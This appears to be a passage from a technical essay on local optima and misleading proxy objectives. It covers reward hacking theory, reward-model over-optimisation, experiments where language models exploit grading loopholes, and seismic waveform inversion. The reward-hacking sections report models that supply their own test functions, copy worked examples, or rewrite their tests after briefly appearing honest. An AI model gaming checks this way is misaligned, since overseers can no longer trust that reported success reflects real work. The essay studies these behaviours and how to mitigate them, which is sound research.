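Florensa and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for distance from the goal. It made little difference to the ring task but considerably hurt the key task, where the robot must insert the key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back. For distant starting positions, the penalty created a local optimum that drew the policy in, and the curriculum did not remove it. Near the goal, the penalty added little because the success reward was already enough to learn from.

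### Comparison

The last column of the table shows whether a method can help when the proxy's global optimum is wrong. Methods that make a success-only reward learnable, such as Sibling Rivalry, can help indirectly because the designer no longer needs a misleading hint, but they do not correct a wrong test for success. By contrast, potential-based shaping leaves the optimum unchanged, and rollback only gives training another attempt.

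| Method | What it changes | What it assumes | Can it help if the proxy's global optimum is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | The steps | Barriers are low enough to cross | No, it favours the proxy's lower minimum |
| Large steps | The steps | The good solution lies in a wide valley | Only if the wrong optimum is narrow |
| Momentum | The steps | The run starts high enough to coast over barriers | Not reliably |
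| Restarts | The starting point | The good basin is not tiny | Yes, if something other than the proxy picks the run to keep |
| Kicks at saddle points | The steps | The obstacle is a saddle, not a minimum or plateau | No |
| Entropy bonus | The objective | A more random policy is acceptable | Slightly, by keeping other actions in use |
| Continuation | The objective, in stages | The easy version leads to the right valley | No, unless training stops at an earlier stage |
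| Delightful Policy Gradient | The weight of each action | Shared parameters do not hide rare disasters | No, it may arrive there sooner |
| Novelty search | What selection rewards | Useful behaviours are not lost among easy new ones | Yes, if the test for success is right |
| Quality diversity | Which candidates compete | The cells separate the stepping stones | Partly, because the archive holds alternatives to check |
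| Go-Explore | Where exploration starts | The agent can return to earlier states | Only by replacing a misleading hint |
| Demonstrations | The examples or starting states | Someone can perform the task | Partly, but further training may undo the benefit |
| Reverse curriculum | Where episodes start | Resets, a known goal state and reversible moves | Only by replacing a misleading hint |

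## What happens when training reaches the proxy's best solution and it is wrong?

If the proxy's best solution is bad, a method that crosses barriers and plateaus does harm by working well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies leave room for this. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

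J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The proxy is safe even though it ignores a room, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

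Even the safe proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half of the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy does things. Let η(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s:

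η(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(state s and action a at step t)

The policy's expected reward is the sum of η(s, a) R(s, a) over all states and actions, where η(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s. A reward R can therefore be treated as a vector in the space of these frequencies. Suppose we remove from the proxy and true rewards the part that no change of policy can affect, then scale both to length 1. If the angle between them is θ, a small move along R_proxy − R_true changes the proxy reward in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true reward in proportion to cos θ − 1, so the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls unless θ is zero.

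This argument requires the set of policies to contain an open subset, meaning some policy around which every small change in the action probabilities is allowed. Skalse and colleagues prove that for such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Examples of such sets are the softmax policies with a separate logit for each action in each state, the policies whose proxy score is within any fixed distance of the best, and the nearly deterministic policies.

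For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. A neural network with fewer parameters than the task has state-action pairs falls between these cases, because it can represent infinitely many policies but cannot vary them in every direction. The theorem does not settle whether such a proxy exists for these networks.

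The definition is also strict, since one pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if training would never go from one to the other, or if the loss of true reward is tiny. Skalse and colleagues remark that a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot could not be expected to do that. They stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

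### Why the true reward often rises first

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same frequencies to explain the familiar pattern in which training on a proxy helps for a while and then does damage. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. Each reward is linear on this polytope, so every local optimum is also a global one, and steepest ascent on the proxy always reaches the proxy's best policy. The traps and plateaus of policy gradients come from the way parameters map to frequencies. Steepest ascent first moves straight through the interior in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between this direction and that of the true reward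 is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face, and the true reward may then fall.

A task whose polytope is a square is enough to show the turn. An agent faces one of two equally likely situations and can press a button or not. The proxy reward for pressing is 4 in the first situation and 2 in the second, while the true reward is 4 in the first and −2 in the second. If the agent presses with probability p in the first situation and q in the second, its expected proxy reward is 2p + q and its expected true reward is 2p − q.

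| Point on the path | p | q | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Path reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Proxy's best policy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Until p reaches 1, pressing more in both situations is a net gain. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to press more often in the second situation, which does harm.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward falls in this way in small artificial tasks: grids, trees and random transition tables of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards and mixed them to get proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate for real proxies, which people design to resemble the goal. They increased the pressure on the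 proxy by shrinking an entropy bonus, and their unusually good optimiser solved each version almost exactly, so no run could get stuck before reaching the best solution. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, cited by Skalse and colleagues, instead built proxies by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five.

### When to stop

If the designer can bound the angle between the two rewards, the geometry gives a stopping rule. Let θ be the bound and let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy reward. The step raises the proxy by ‖R_proxy‖ cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward may lie up to θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ from the step, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. So a fall is possible as soon as φ > 90° − θ, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is to stop when

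gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖

During steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once one step fails the test, all later steps fail too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the best worst-case outcome of any point on the path.

In the button task, the proxy has length √5, about 2.24, and its angle to the true reward is 53 degrees. Using that angle as the bound gives a threshold of 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79. On the first stretch, the proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. Along the edge it rises by only 1, so training stops on reaching the edge, with a true reward of 1.25. If the bound were below about 27 degrees, training would continue to the corner. That would be correct, because no true reward within such a small angle of the proxy decreases along the edge.

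The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also lost a lot of true reward, because it stops as soon as any reward within the bound might fall, and the true reward is usually not the one that does. The table shows the loss for the runs with an entropy bonus. A second way of varying the pressure gave similar figures.

| Task | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44.5% | 44.4% |
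| Grid with a safe path | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Grid with random rewards | 28.8% | 21.1% |
| Tree | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Random transitions | 10.4% | 0.1% |

The loss tended to be smaller when the angle θ was small. If the designer sets the bound too low, the guarantee disappears, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of expensive evaluations, such as expert judgements. The rule also needs the policy's state-action frequencies, which are hard to estimate in a large task, and the estimates are noisy.

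### Over-optimising a reward model

For learned reward models, researchers have measured the rise and fall directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for the true objective, and trained language models against other reward models that imitate it. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score follows the curve

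R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at a distance e, or about 2.7, times as large. If the curve holds that far out, a policy with 7.4 times the KL divergence of the best one has lost all it had gained.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same curve fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic, even though GPT-4's judgement of the answers now stood in for the true objective.

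### How a hack takes over

A learned reward can diverge from quality gradually, but a program that marks answers usually has a loophole that the model either exploits or does not. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tracked this kind of exploitation in 325 training runs on programming problems, using environments that deliberately contained one of two loopholes. One let the model supply its own test function, and the other let it pass by reproducing the worked examples in the prompt. Exploiting either loophole earned the same reward as writing a correct program.

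The onset of hacking here means the first training step at which at least half of the samples hack. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem all affected when onset occurred, and the timing also varied between runs with identical settings.

Their simulator predicts the onset of hacking without running the training itself. For each problem, it stores only the probabilities that the model answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws samples from these probabilities, then updates them for all the problems using effects learned from real runs, so hacking on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset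 for eight untried training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict the onset in five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67.

Both methods had zero error on one of the eight set-ups, probably because hacking never reached half of the samples before the runs ended. Excluding that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9 per cent. The test also covers only one family of models and a known loophole with a reliable detector, so its results are no guide to hacks that nobody has noticed.

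The predictions helped in choosing the order of the problems. Four orderings that did well in the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first made the onset earlier, as did drawing more samples per problem, which gives the model more chances to discover a rare hack.

A model can also seem honest shortly before it starts hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could rewrite their own tests tried to do so from the start, but their attempts failed for about ten steps. They then switched to solving the problems properly, and after about 25 steps went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. This happened with all five random seeds for both models.

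### Can a hack become a trap?

A hack that earns no more than an honest solution can still crowd it out, just as one correct method can crowd out another when entropy collapses. Suppose a model hacks 20 per cent of the time, solves the problem honestly 10 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. Hacks and honest solutions both earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0. The hack's logit rises twice as fast as the honest solution's because the hack is twice as common. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each behaviour, by the time failures fall to 1 per cent, hacks make up about 92 per cent of samples and honest solutions have dropped from 10 to 6.5 per cent. If honest solutions had started out more common than the hack, they would have crowded it out.

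Closing the loophole at this stage may not be enough. If the model almost never solves a problem legitimately, training will plateau even with the corrected reward, because nearly every group of samples will contain only failures. Going back to a checkpoint from before the model began exploiting the loophole avoids this.

That is an inference from how the gradient works, and the experiments support parts of it. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), when all the prompts shared parameters, the share of hacks ranged from 5.1 per cent to 100 per cent across conditions, and accuracy from 92.6 per cent down to zero. When each prompt had its own parameters, the policy always hacked less than its starting model did. Shared parameters presumably let a hack spread from prompts where it is common to prompts where the policy would otherwise have learned honest solutions.

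*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that hacks can keep a model from learning the intended behaviour. In one sorting task, a language model with 135 million parameters could not distinguish prompts where a hack earned reward from prompts where it earned none, so it tried the hack on all of them and never learned to sort. A variant of the paper's arithmetic task also supports this. When half of the prompts had no loophole, and the model could tell which, every training method compared reached roughly the same skill at the intended task, presumably because the model kept practising it on those prompts. Deng and colleagues similarly conjecture that when easy problems come first, honest solutions to the remaining hard problems are too rare to compete, which would explain why hacking starts early.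 A direct test would be to close the loophole at various times after hacking starts and measure how long the honest solution takes to return.

### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty towards the starting model is also the usual precaution against over-optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

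where x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref the starting model. As with an entropy bonus, the best policy has a simple form if every answer has its own logit:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives 100 honest solutions for every hack. If both earn the same reward, the exponential factors are equal and the best policy keeps the ratio of 100 to 1. If the hack scores 0.2 higher, the ratio falls to about 14 to 1 with β = 0.1, and with β = 0.02 there are about 220 hacks for every honest solution. So the penalty keeps a hack rare if the starting model rarely uses it and it earns no more reward than an honest solution. A hack that earns more reward becomes much more common unless β is large, and a large β also limits how much the model can learn.

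The experiments give little reason to rely on the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, and it widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar hacking in an 8-billion-parameter model at every penalty weight tested from 0 to 0.1. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way*, ordinary training was already making hacks rarer, but raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit the penalty.

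### Repairing the reward during training

Improving the reward addresses the fault directly. In the geometry above, it reduces the angle between the proxy and the true objective, so the true objective is less likely to fall and training can go further before it has to stop. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) improves the reward during training. At intervals, a language model reads recent answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every new answer.

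They tested the method on clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. With the evolving penalties, training could run longer and the benchmark results improved. The gains held even after they retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, which suggests that a single round of repairs does not fix every problem. The method depends on a language model that can recognise the bad habits, and the repaired reward is still hackable in the strict sense.

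### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues keep the faulty reward and try to control which parameters learn the hack. They add two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to a language model. A monitor flags some hacks. Samples it doesn't flag train both adapters, while flagged samples train only the "forget" adapter, at double strength. After training, they delete the forget adapter and keep the other. They also train the kept adapter without the forget adapter, usually in a separate environment without loopholes, so that the model still works after the deletion.

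The main test trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with three kinds of loophole, only one of which the monitor could detect. Penalising only the detected hacks was not enough in this study. With gradient routing, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38 per cent of samples during training. After the deletion, it hacked 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent before training, and its solve rate on a version without loopholes was about 16 percentage points higher. Adding the two adapters and deleting one without routing left a hacking rate of about 22 per cent, so the routing itself made a difference. These figures are averages over eight runs with routing and three for the comparisons.

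Part of the protection came from the crowding out described above. The model had settled on the detectable hack and never developed the others, so one deletion removed nearly all its hacking. But crowding out also meant that gradient routing did not help in the sorting task where the model tried only the hack, because the remaining adapter had no honest behaviour to learn. The deletion can also remove useful skills, and it may miss hacks that rely on different features from the flagged hacks. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail and used simple rule-based monitors, so it is still unclear how often the method would beat a penalty in ordinary training.

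### When a local optimum is the better place to stop

In the double well tilted the wrong way, the run that got stuck had the nearly perfect solution. The designer can recognise such a case only with a measure of quality other than the proxy score, even a slow or expensive one.

The stakes depend on how far the true reward would fall if training continued. In the button task, stopping at the edge gains 0.25 if the true reward is 2p − q and loses 0.25 if the proxy was right, so stopping is better on average only if the proxy is more likely wrong than right. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues where the true reward fell, a straight line fitted to the results suggests that their cautious stopping rule breaks even when the drop is about a fifth of the range of true reward. For smaller drops, the rule lost more on average than it saved. The scatter around the line is wide, and a rule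 with a better estimate of the angle would break even at a smaller drop.

A local optimum has the advantage of holding training in place without anyone having to decide when to stop, but a different optimiser may escape it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot on which researchers had tested algorithms for years. A stronger optimiser found a way of cartwheeling that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Cartwheeling had always earned more reward, but weaker algorithms had not found it. Changing the learning rate, model size or exploration method can also let training escape a local optimum, so a proxy that was harmless in earlier runs needs checking again.

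## How do inverse problems avoid false minima?

In some fields, there are physical reasons to expect the proxy's best solution to be a good one. An inverse problem means inferring hidden causes from measurements. Its forward model is the calculation that predicts the measurements from a guess at the causes, and its misfit measures how far the predictions are from the recordings. If the forward model is accurate and the recordings contain no noise, the true causes have a misfit of zero, and no other guess can do better. The main danger is then that the search stops too early. (Whether the same remedies work when the objective itself is wrong is a separate question.)

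Geophysicists have long struggled with false minima in full waveform inversion, which infers the velocity of seismic waves in underground rock. At sea, a ship fires an airgun and tows a cable of underwater microphones, which record the returning waves for several seconds. The true goal is an accurate map of the velocities, and the proxy is the misfit between the recorded waves and simulated ones.

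A simple forward model solves the acoustic wave equation,

m(x) ∂²u/∂t² − ∇²u = s(x, t)

where u is the pressure at place x and time t, s is the source, and m(x) is 1/v(x)², with v the velocity. The predicted recordings are the values of u at the receivers. The record from one receiver is a trace, and the usual misfit adds up the squared differences over all traces:

J = ½ Σ ∫ [f(t) − g(t)]² dt

Here f is the predicted trace and g is the recorded one. A map can contain tens of thousands of unknown velocities, but computing the gradient takes only two simulations per source, as Engquist and Yang (2021) explain in *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion*. The first predicts the recordings, and the second sends the differences back into the ground from the receivers. A new misfit is easy to try because it changes only what the second simulation sends back.

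### Half a period too late

A wave that travels 4 km at 2 km/s arrives after 2 s. If the guessed velocity is 1.88 km/s, the predicted wave arrives about 0.13 s late. For a steady sinusoid with frequency f and timing error τ, the average squared difference is proportional to

1 − cos(2πfτ)

The loss is zero whenever τ is a whole number of periods, and gradient descent moves τ to the nearest such value. Gradient descent therefore corrects the error only if τ starts at less than half a period, 1/(2f).

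| Frequency | Half a period | Where descent from 0.13 s ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Hz | 0.333 s | 0 |
| 3 Hz | 0.167 s | 0 |
| 5 Hz | 0.100 s | 0.200 s |
| 8 Hz | 0.063 s | 0.125 s |
| 12 Hz | 0.042 s | 0.167 s |

At 5 Hz, descent delays the simulated wave further, until it is one full period late. The estimated velocity falls to 1.82 km/s, even further from the true value. Geophysicists call this cycle skipping. Distant receivers are more likely to cause it because timing errors grow with path length.

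Real sources emit short pulses, so a match with the wrong peak isn't perfect. One standard test pulse, the Ricker wavelet, has a tall peak between two shallower troughs. If its strongest frequency is 5 Hz and the timing error starts at 0.13 s, descent ends at a spurious local optimum at 0.18 s. The misfit there is far worse than at the correct match, and still 88 per cent of its value for pulses that don't overlap. With starting errors above about 0.3 s, the pulses barely overlap, so descent starts on a nearly flat plateau.

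### Low frequencies first

Frequency continuation fits the lowest frequencies first and uses the result as the starting point for higher ones, like the continuation methods in machine learning. In the example, the 3 Hz stage has to bring the error below 0.10 s before a 5 Hz stage can start, and below 0.033 s before a 15 Hz stage can start. The later stages are necessary because low frequencies limit the detail an inversion can recover, as *Bayesian full waveform inversion with learned prior using deep convolutional autoencoder* (2025) notes. At 2 km/s, a 3 Hz wave is 667 metres long and a 15 Hz wave is 133 metres long.

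Many surveys lack usable low frequencies. *Seismic full waveform inversion via a physics-guided Fourier representation neural network* (2026) attributes this to weak sources, limited receivers and strong background noise. Without these frequencies, inversion has trouble finding the broad pattern of velocities, which determines when waves arrive. In *Full-waveform inversion with adaptive anisotropic Gaussian primitives* (2026), ordinary inversion failed in a test with nothing below 8 Hz. Continuation through 12 Hz, 15 Hz and then the full band recovered the shallow layers but left velocities far too high in one area below about 0.7 km.

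Following only one solution is risky when the lowest available frequency still allows several. *Bayesian Geometric Inversion for Wave Equation* (2026) therefore keeps several candidates from the low-frequency stage and follows each to higher frequencies. This takes more computation, but a candidate that looks slightly worse at first can still turn out to be the best one later.

Better equipment can supply the low frequencies whose absence causes false minima. *Full waveform inversion beyond the Born approximation* (Operto, Gholami and colleagues, 2022) mentions seismic sources designed to emit frequencies from about 1.5 Hz upwards. For older surveys, *Constructive Reuse of Free-Surface Ghost Wavefields in Marine Seismic Data* (2026) recovers some low-frequency energy from echoes off the sea surface, but does not test whether this improves inversion.

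### Measuring the delay itself

Least squares compares two traces instant by instant, so it treats a delayed pulse as an error in height. Optimal transport measures how far the signal has to move. In *Application of Optimal Transport and the Quadratic Wasserstein Metric to Full-Waveform Inversion*, Yang, Engquist and colleagues (2016) compare the two traces to piles of sand, each with a total mass of 1. The squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum, over all the sand moved, of mass times the square of the distance it travels to reshape one pile into the other. If one pile is a copy of the other shifted by τ, every grain moves by τ and the squared Wasserstein distance is τ², which has a single minimum at τ = 0 whatever the signal's frequency.

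Engquist and Yang prove a more general result, in which the predicted pulse may also be stretched by a factor λ. For one trace the squared distance is

τ² + 2bτ(λ − 1) + a(λ − 1)²

where b is the average arrival time of the recorded sand and a is the average of its square. Because a is larger than b² for any pulse that lasts for some time, this is strictly convex in τ and λ together.

The theorem applies only to probability densities, which are never negative and integrate to 1. Seismic traces take both positive and negative values, so they must first be converted into densities, and the conversion can destroy the convexity.

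| Conversion | Convex in shifts? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Treat positive and negative parts separately | Yes | The gradient has jumps |
| Square the signal | Yes | No gradient where the signal is zero, and its sign is lost |
| Add a constant, then rescale | No | A false minimum can return |
| Softplus, log(1 + e^(bf)), then rescale | Yes, if b is large enough | Suppresses the negative parts |

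Adding a constant raises the quiet stretches of the trace as well as the pulse. The mass in a late peak then no longer has to move the full distance, because the raised baseline near its destination can supply some of the mass needed there. Yang and colleagues call the loss of convexity a serious problem, but report that this conversion works remarkably well on realistic examples.

A likely reason is that optimal transport favours low frequencies. For small differences, the squared distance weights each frequency f by roughly 1/f², so a 3 Hz component counts 25 times as much as a 15 Hz component of the same strength. Engquist and Yang prove that adding a constant also makes the transport smoother, which strengthens the low frequencies in the gradient. This emphasis also has a drawback. Qiu (2020) warns in *Analysis of Seismic Inversion with Optimal Transportation and Softplus Encoding* that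 optimal transport tends to give smooth maps without fine detail.

The setting b determines how much of the convexity is kept. For a Ricker wavelet with a peak of 1, a related conversion, e^(bf), with b = 4 makes the peak about 55 times as high as the quiet parts of the signal. It also shrinks the troughs to about a sixth of the quiet level, so the result is close to a single peak. With b = 0.5, the peak is only 1.65 times the quiet level, and the misfit is no longer convex. But a very large b amplifies noise and can produce numbers too large for the computer. For softplus, Engquist and Yang prove that the misfit is convex over a limited range of shifts and stretches when b is above some threshold.

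There is another gap between the theorem and the task. Inversion adjusts velocities, not shifts. For a pulse that travels a distance x through uniform rock with true velocity v*, the squared distance is

x² (1/v − 1/v*)²

which is convex in v only up to 1.5 v*. It still has a single minimum, so descent from any starting velocity heads towards v*. Mahankali (2020), in *The convexity of optimal transport-based waveform inversion for certain structured velocity models*, proves convexity in the velocity parameter for uniform rock and a few other simple patterns, such as a velocity that rises steadily with depth. In real rock, many pulses arrive by different routes and shift by different amounts, and none of these theorems guarantees a single minimum.

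Early tests were small. In *Optimal Transport for Seismic Full Waveform Inversion* (2016), an inversion of noisy data recovered all twelve unknown velocities to within 0.01 after 132 iterations, starting from an error of 0.25 in each.

### Comparing outlines

An envelope is the smooth outline of an oscillating signal. The usual way to compute it is

e(t) = √(d(t)² + d_H(t)²)

where d is the trace and d_H its Hilbert transform, which shifts every frequency by a quarter of a period. A pulse that swings up and down becomes a single hump, so there are no neighbouring peaks to match by mistake. The method depends on the pulse being short. The envelope of an endless sinusoid is a constant and carries no information about timing.

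In *Mitigating Cycle Skipping in Full Waveform Inversion Using Max-Pooling-Based Approximate Envelope*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a cruder outline by replacing each value with the highest in a small block of neighbouring times and receivers. After q passes, each value is the highest among q + 1 time samples at q + 1 receivers. They also tested dividing the recordings into patches and computing the misfit separately in each, so that strong early waves do not outweigh faint echoes from deep rock.

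The tests used two standard artificial maps, Overthrust and Marmousi, data with frequencies below 3 Hz removed, and a starting guess in which velocity simply rises with depth. The table gives the typical (root mean square) velocity error in km/s after 50 iterations on Overthrust and 200 on Marmousi.

| Misfit | Overthrust | Marmousi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difference | 0.102 | 0.252 |
| Hilbert envelope | 0.153 | 0.220 |
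| Highest-value outline | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| Highest-value outline in patches | 0.051 | 0.140 |

The Hilbert envelope did worse than no envelope on one of the two maps, so removing oscillations is not enough by itself. The new outline kept the two pulses in a test signal separate for q below 26 but merged them at q = 36. Merging two echoes makes the misfit smoother but removes the evidence that there are two layers. Mu and colleagues chose q separately for each data set, using 10, 18, and 4 for a field survey off Australia.

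On the field data, the ordinary difference and the Hilbert envelope both produced false patches of low velocity. The researchers also checked the velocities without relying on the misfit, by making images of the same layers from waves arriving at different angles. If the velocities are right, a layer should appear at the same depth in every image. The depths matched well when the velocities came from the new outlines and poorly when they came from the other two misfits.

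A pretrained network can also compare predicted and recorded seismic traces. In *Foundation Model-Assisted Full Waveform Inversion*, Alfarhan, Ravasi and colleagues (2026) used a network trained to fill in hidden parts of earthquake recordings. They ran both traces through it and took the squared difference between its internal outputs. On two shifted pulses, this misfit had a broader, smoother basin around the right answer than least squares did. The same network with random weights did not consistently remove the false minima, so the training mattered as well as the design.

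The network's misfit gave least squares a good starting map, but switching too soon undid the benefit. On a two-dimensional Overthrust test, Alfarhan and colleagues compared the network's misfit with a blend that gradually shifted from it to least squares over the first 100 iterations. The blend did worse, apparently because cycle skipping returned before the broad pattern of velocities was right. In a three-dimensional version, least squares alone stalled near its starting guess, but it recovered the main structures when it followed a stage that used the network's misfit.

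### Fitting the data before the physics

Extended models change the constraint instead of the comparison. Ordinary inversion always computes a wavefield that obeys the wave equation for the current velocities, even if it matches the recordings badly. An extended model treats the wavefield u as an unknown too and minimises

‖Pu − d‖² + μ‖A(m)u − b‖²

Here d is the recorded data, P picks out the wavefield u at the receivers, and A(m)u = b is the wave equation for the guess m. If μ is small, u can match the recordings almost perfectly even when the velocities are wrong, so there is no timing error to cause a skip. The method then holds u fixed, adjusts m to reduce the violation of the wave equation, and repeats the two steps.

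The idea works even with single numbers in place of fields. Suppose the physical equation is m × u = 6 and the recording is u = 2, so the right answer is m = 3. Starting from m = 1, ordinary inversion predicts u = 6. With μ = 0.1, the first step of the extended method gives u = 2.36, a compromise close to the recording, and the second step sets m to 6/2.36 = 2.54. The next round gives m = 2.80, and further rounds approach 3.

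In this example the recording covers the whole wavefield, but real receivers sit near the surface. Operto and colleagues point out that matching the receivers' recordings to within half a period is necessary but doesn't guarantee the right map, because the wavefield must also be right underground. Repeated rounds are meant to improve the underground wavefield.

The relaxed physics must be tightened again for the final map to obey the wave equation, so *Improving full waveform inversion by wavefield reconstruction* (2018) recommends raising μ over the iterations. A related approach lets the source vary instead of the wavefield. *Full Waveform Inversion by Source Extension* (2020) observes that an unrestricted source can fit the data perfectly for any velocities, in which case a good fit gives no information about the rock. A penalty on unrealistic sources has to supply that information, and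 the choice of penalty rests on modelling assumptions, not on fundamental physics. Wavefield reconstruction also takes more computation, because finding the compromise wavefield means solving a larger system than the ordinary wave equation. *A dual formulation of wavefield reconstruction inversion for large-scale seismic inversion* (2020) describes this as a major drawback for large surveys.

### Knowledge from wells

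A well log records velocities directly along a borehole. In the 5 Hz example, cycle skipping leads the inversion to 1.82 km/s, and a log that puts the velocity between 1.95 and 2.05 km/s would rule this out. *Inspired by Machine Learning Optimization* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that inversions can use well logs by penalizing departures from the logged velocities or by training a network to learn typical velocities from wells. These priors assume that the rock elsewhere resembles the rock in the well.

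A prior can also come from a generative model. *Full waveform inversion method based on diffusion model* (2026) tested this with frequencies below 3 Hz removed. Ordinary inversion gave a badly distorted map, and the basic version of the prior still left errors along some boundaries between layers.

### Thousands of large steps

In a 2025 paper, Mu and colleagues ask whether inversion needs any of these changes. Seismic inversion usually picks each step length by a line search, which tries several lengths and accepts only one that lowers the misfit, so a run stays inside whatever valley it has entered. Neural networks usually train with larger steps, and their loss can rise from one step to the next. Mu and colleagues applied this approach to seismic inversion, using large fixed steps and keeping the ordinary difference between traces as the misfit.

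The experiments removed frequencies below 3 Hz and started from poor guesses that caused cycle skipping. The table shows how long each method ran on three artificial velocity maps. In the simplest map, velocity rises steadily with depth. Adam combines momentum with a separately scaled step for each parameter. The last column uses Adam with a random subset of the sources at each step.

| Map | Plain descent | Momentum | Adam | Adam, random sources |
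|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 70,000 | 12,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Overthrust | 24,000 | 19,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Marmousi2 | 60,000 | 23,000, trap remains | 10,000, trap remains | 6,000 for a reasonable map |

On the simplest map, momentum gave a more accurate result after 12,000 iterations than plain descent did after 70,000. On Overthrust, using random subsets of 10 of the 30 sources gave the same accuracy with 15,000 source calculations instead of 135,000.

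The maps became accurate from the top down. All the recorded waves pass through the shallow rock, so errors there disturb the signals from deeper rock. Mu and colleagues suggest that large steps carry the shallow velocities past narrow local minima, and that once these velocities settle, those in the next layer can too. On Marmousi2, momentum and Adam both stayed in a false minimum deep in the map, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the minimum's wide basin. Large steps behaved the same way in the double well. Using random subsets of sources removed the deep trap, but small errors remained on the left side of the map.

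Adam also worked on the Overthrust model when the data had no frequencies below 5 Hz. After 6,000 iterations, a patch of low velocity remained at a depth of 2 km, but according to the paper, further iterations can correct it.

Plain descent takes considerable computing time. In the later envelope experiments, an Overthrust run with the ordinary misfit took 3.8 seconds per iteration on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 24,000 iterations of plain descent would take about 25 hours to produce a small two-dimensional map. The best envelope run took three and a half minutes, although the two papers report accuracy differently.

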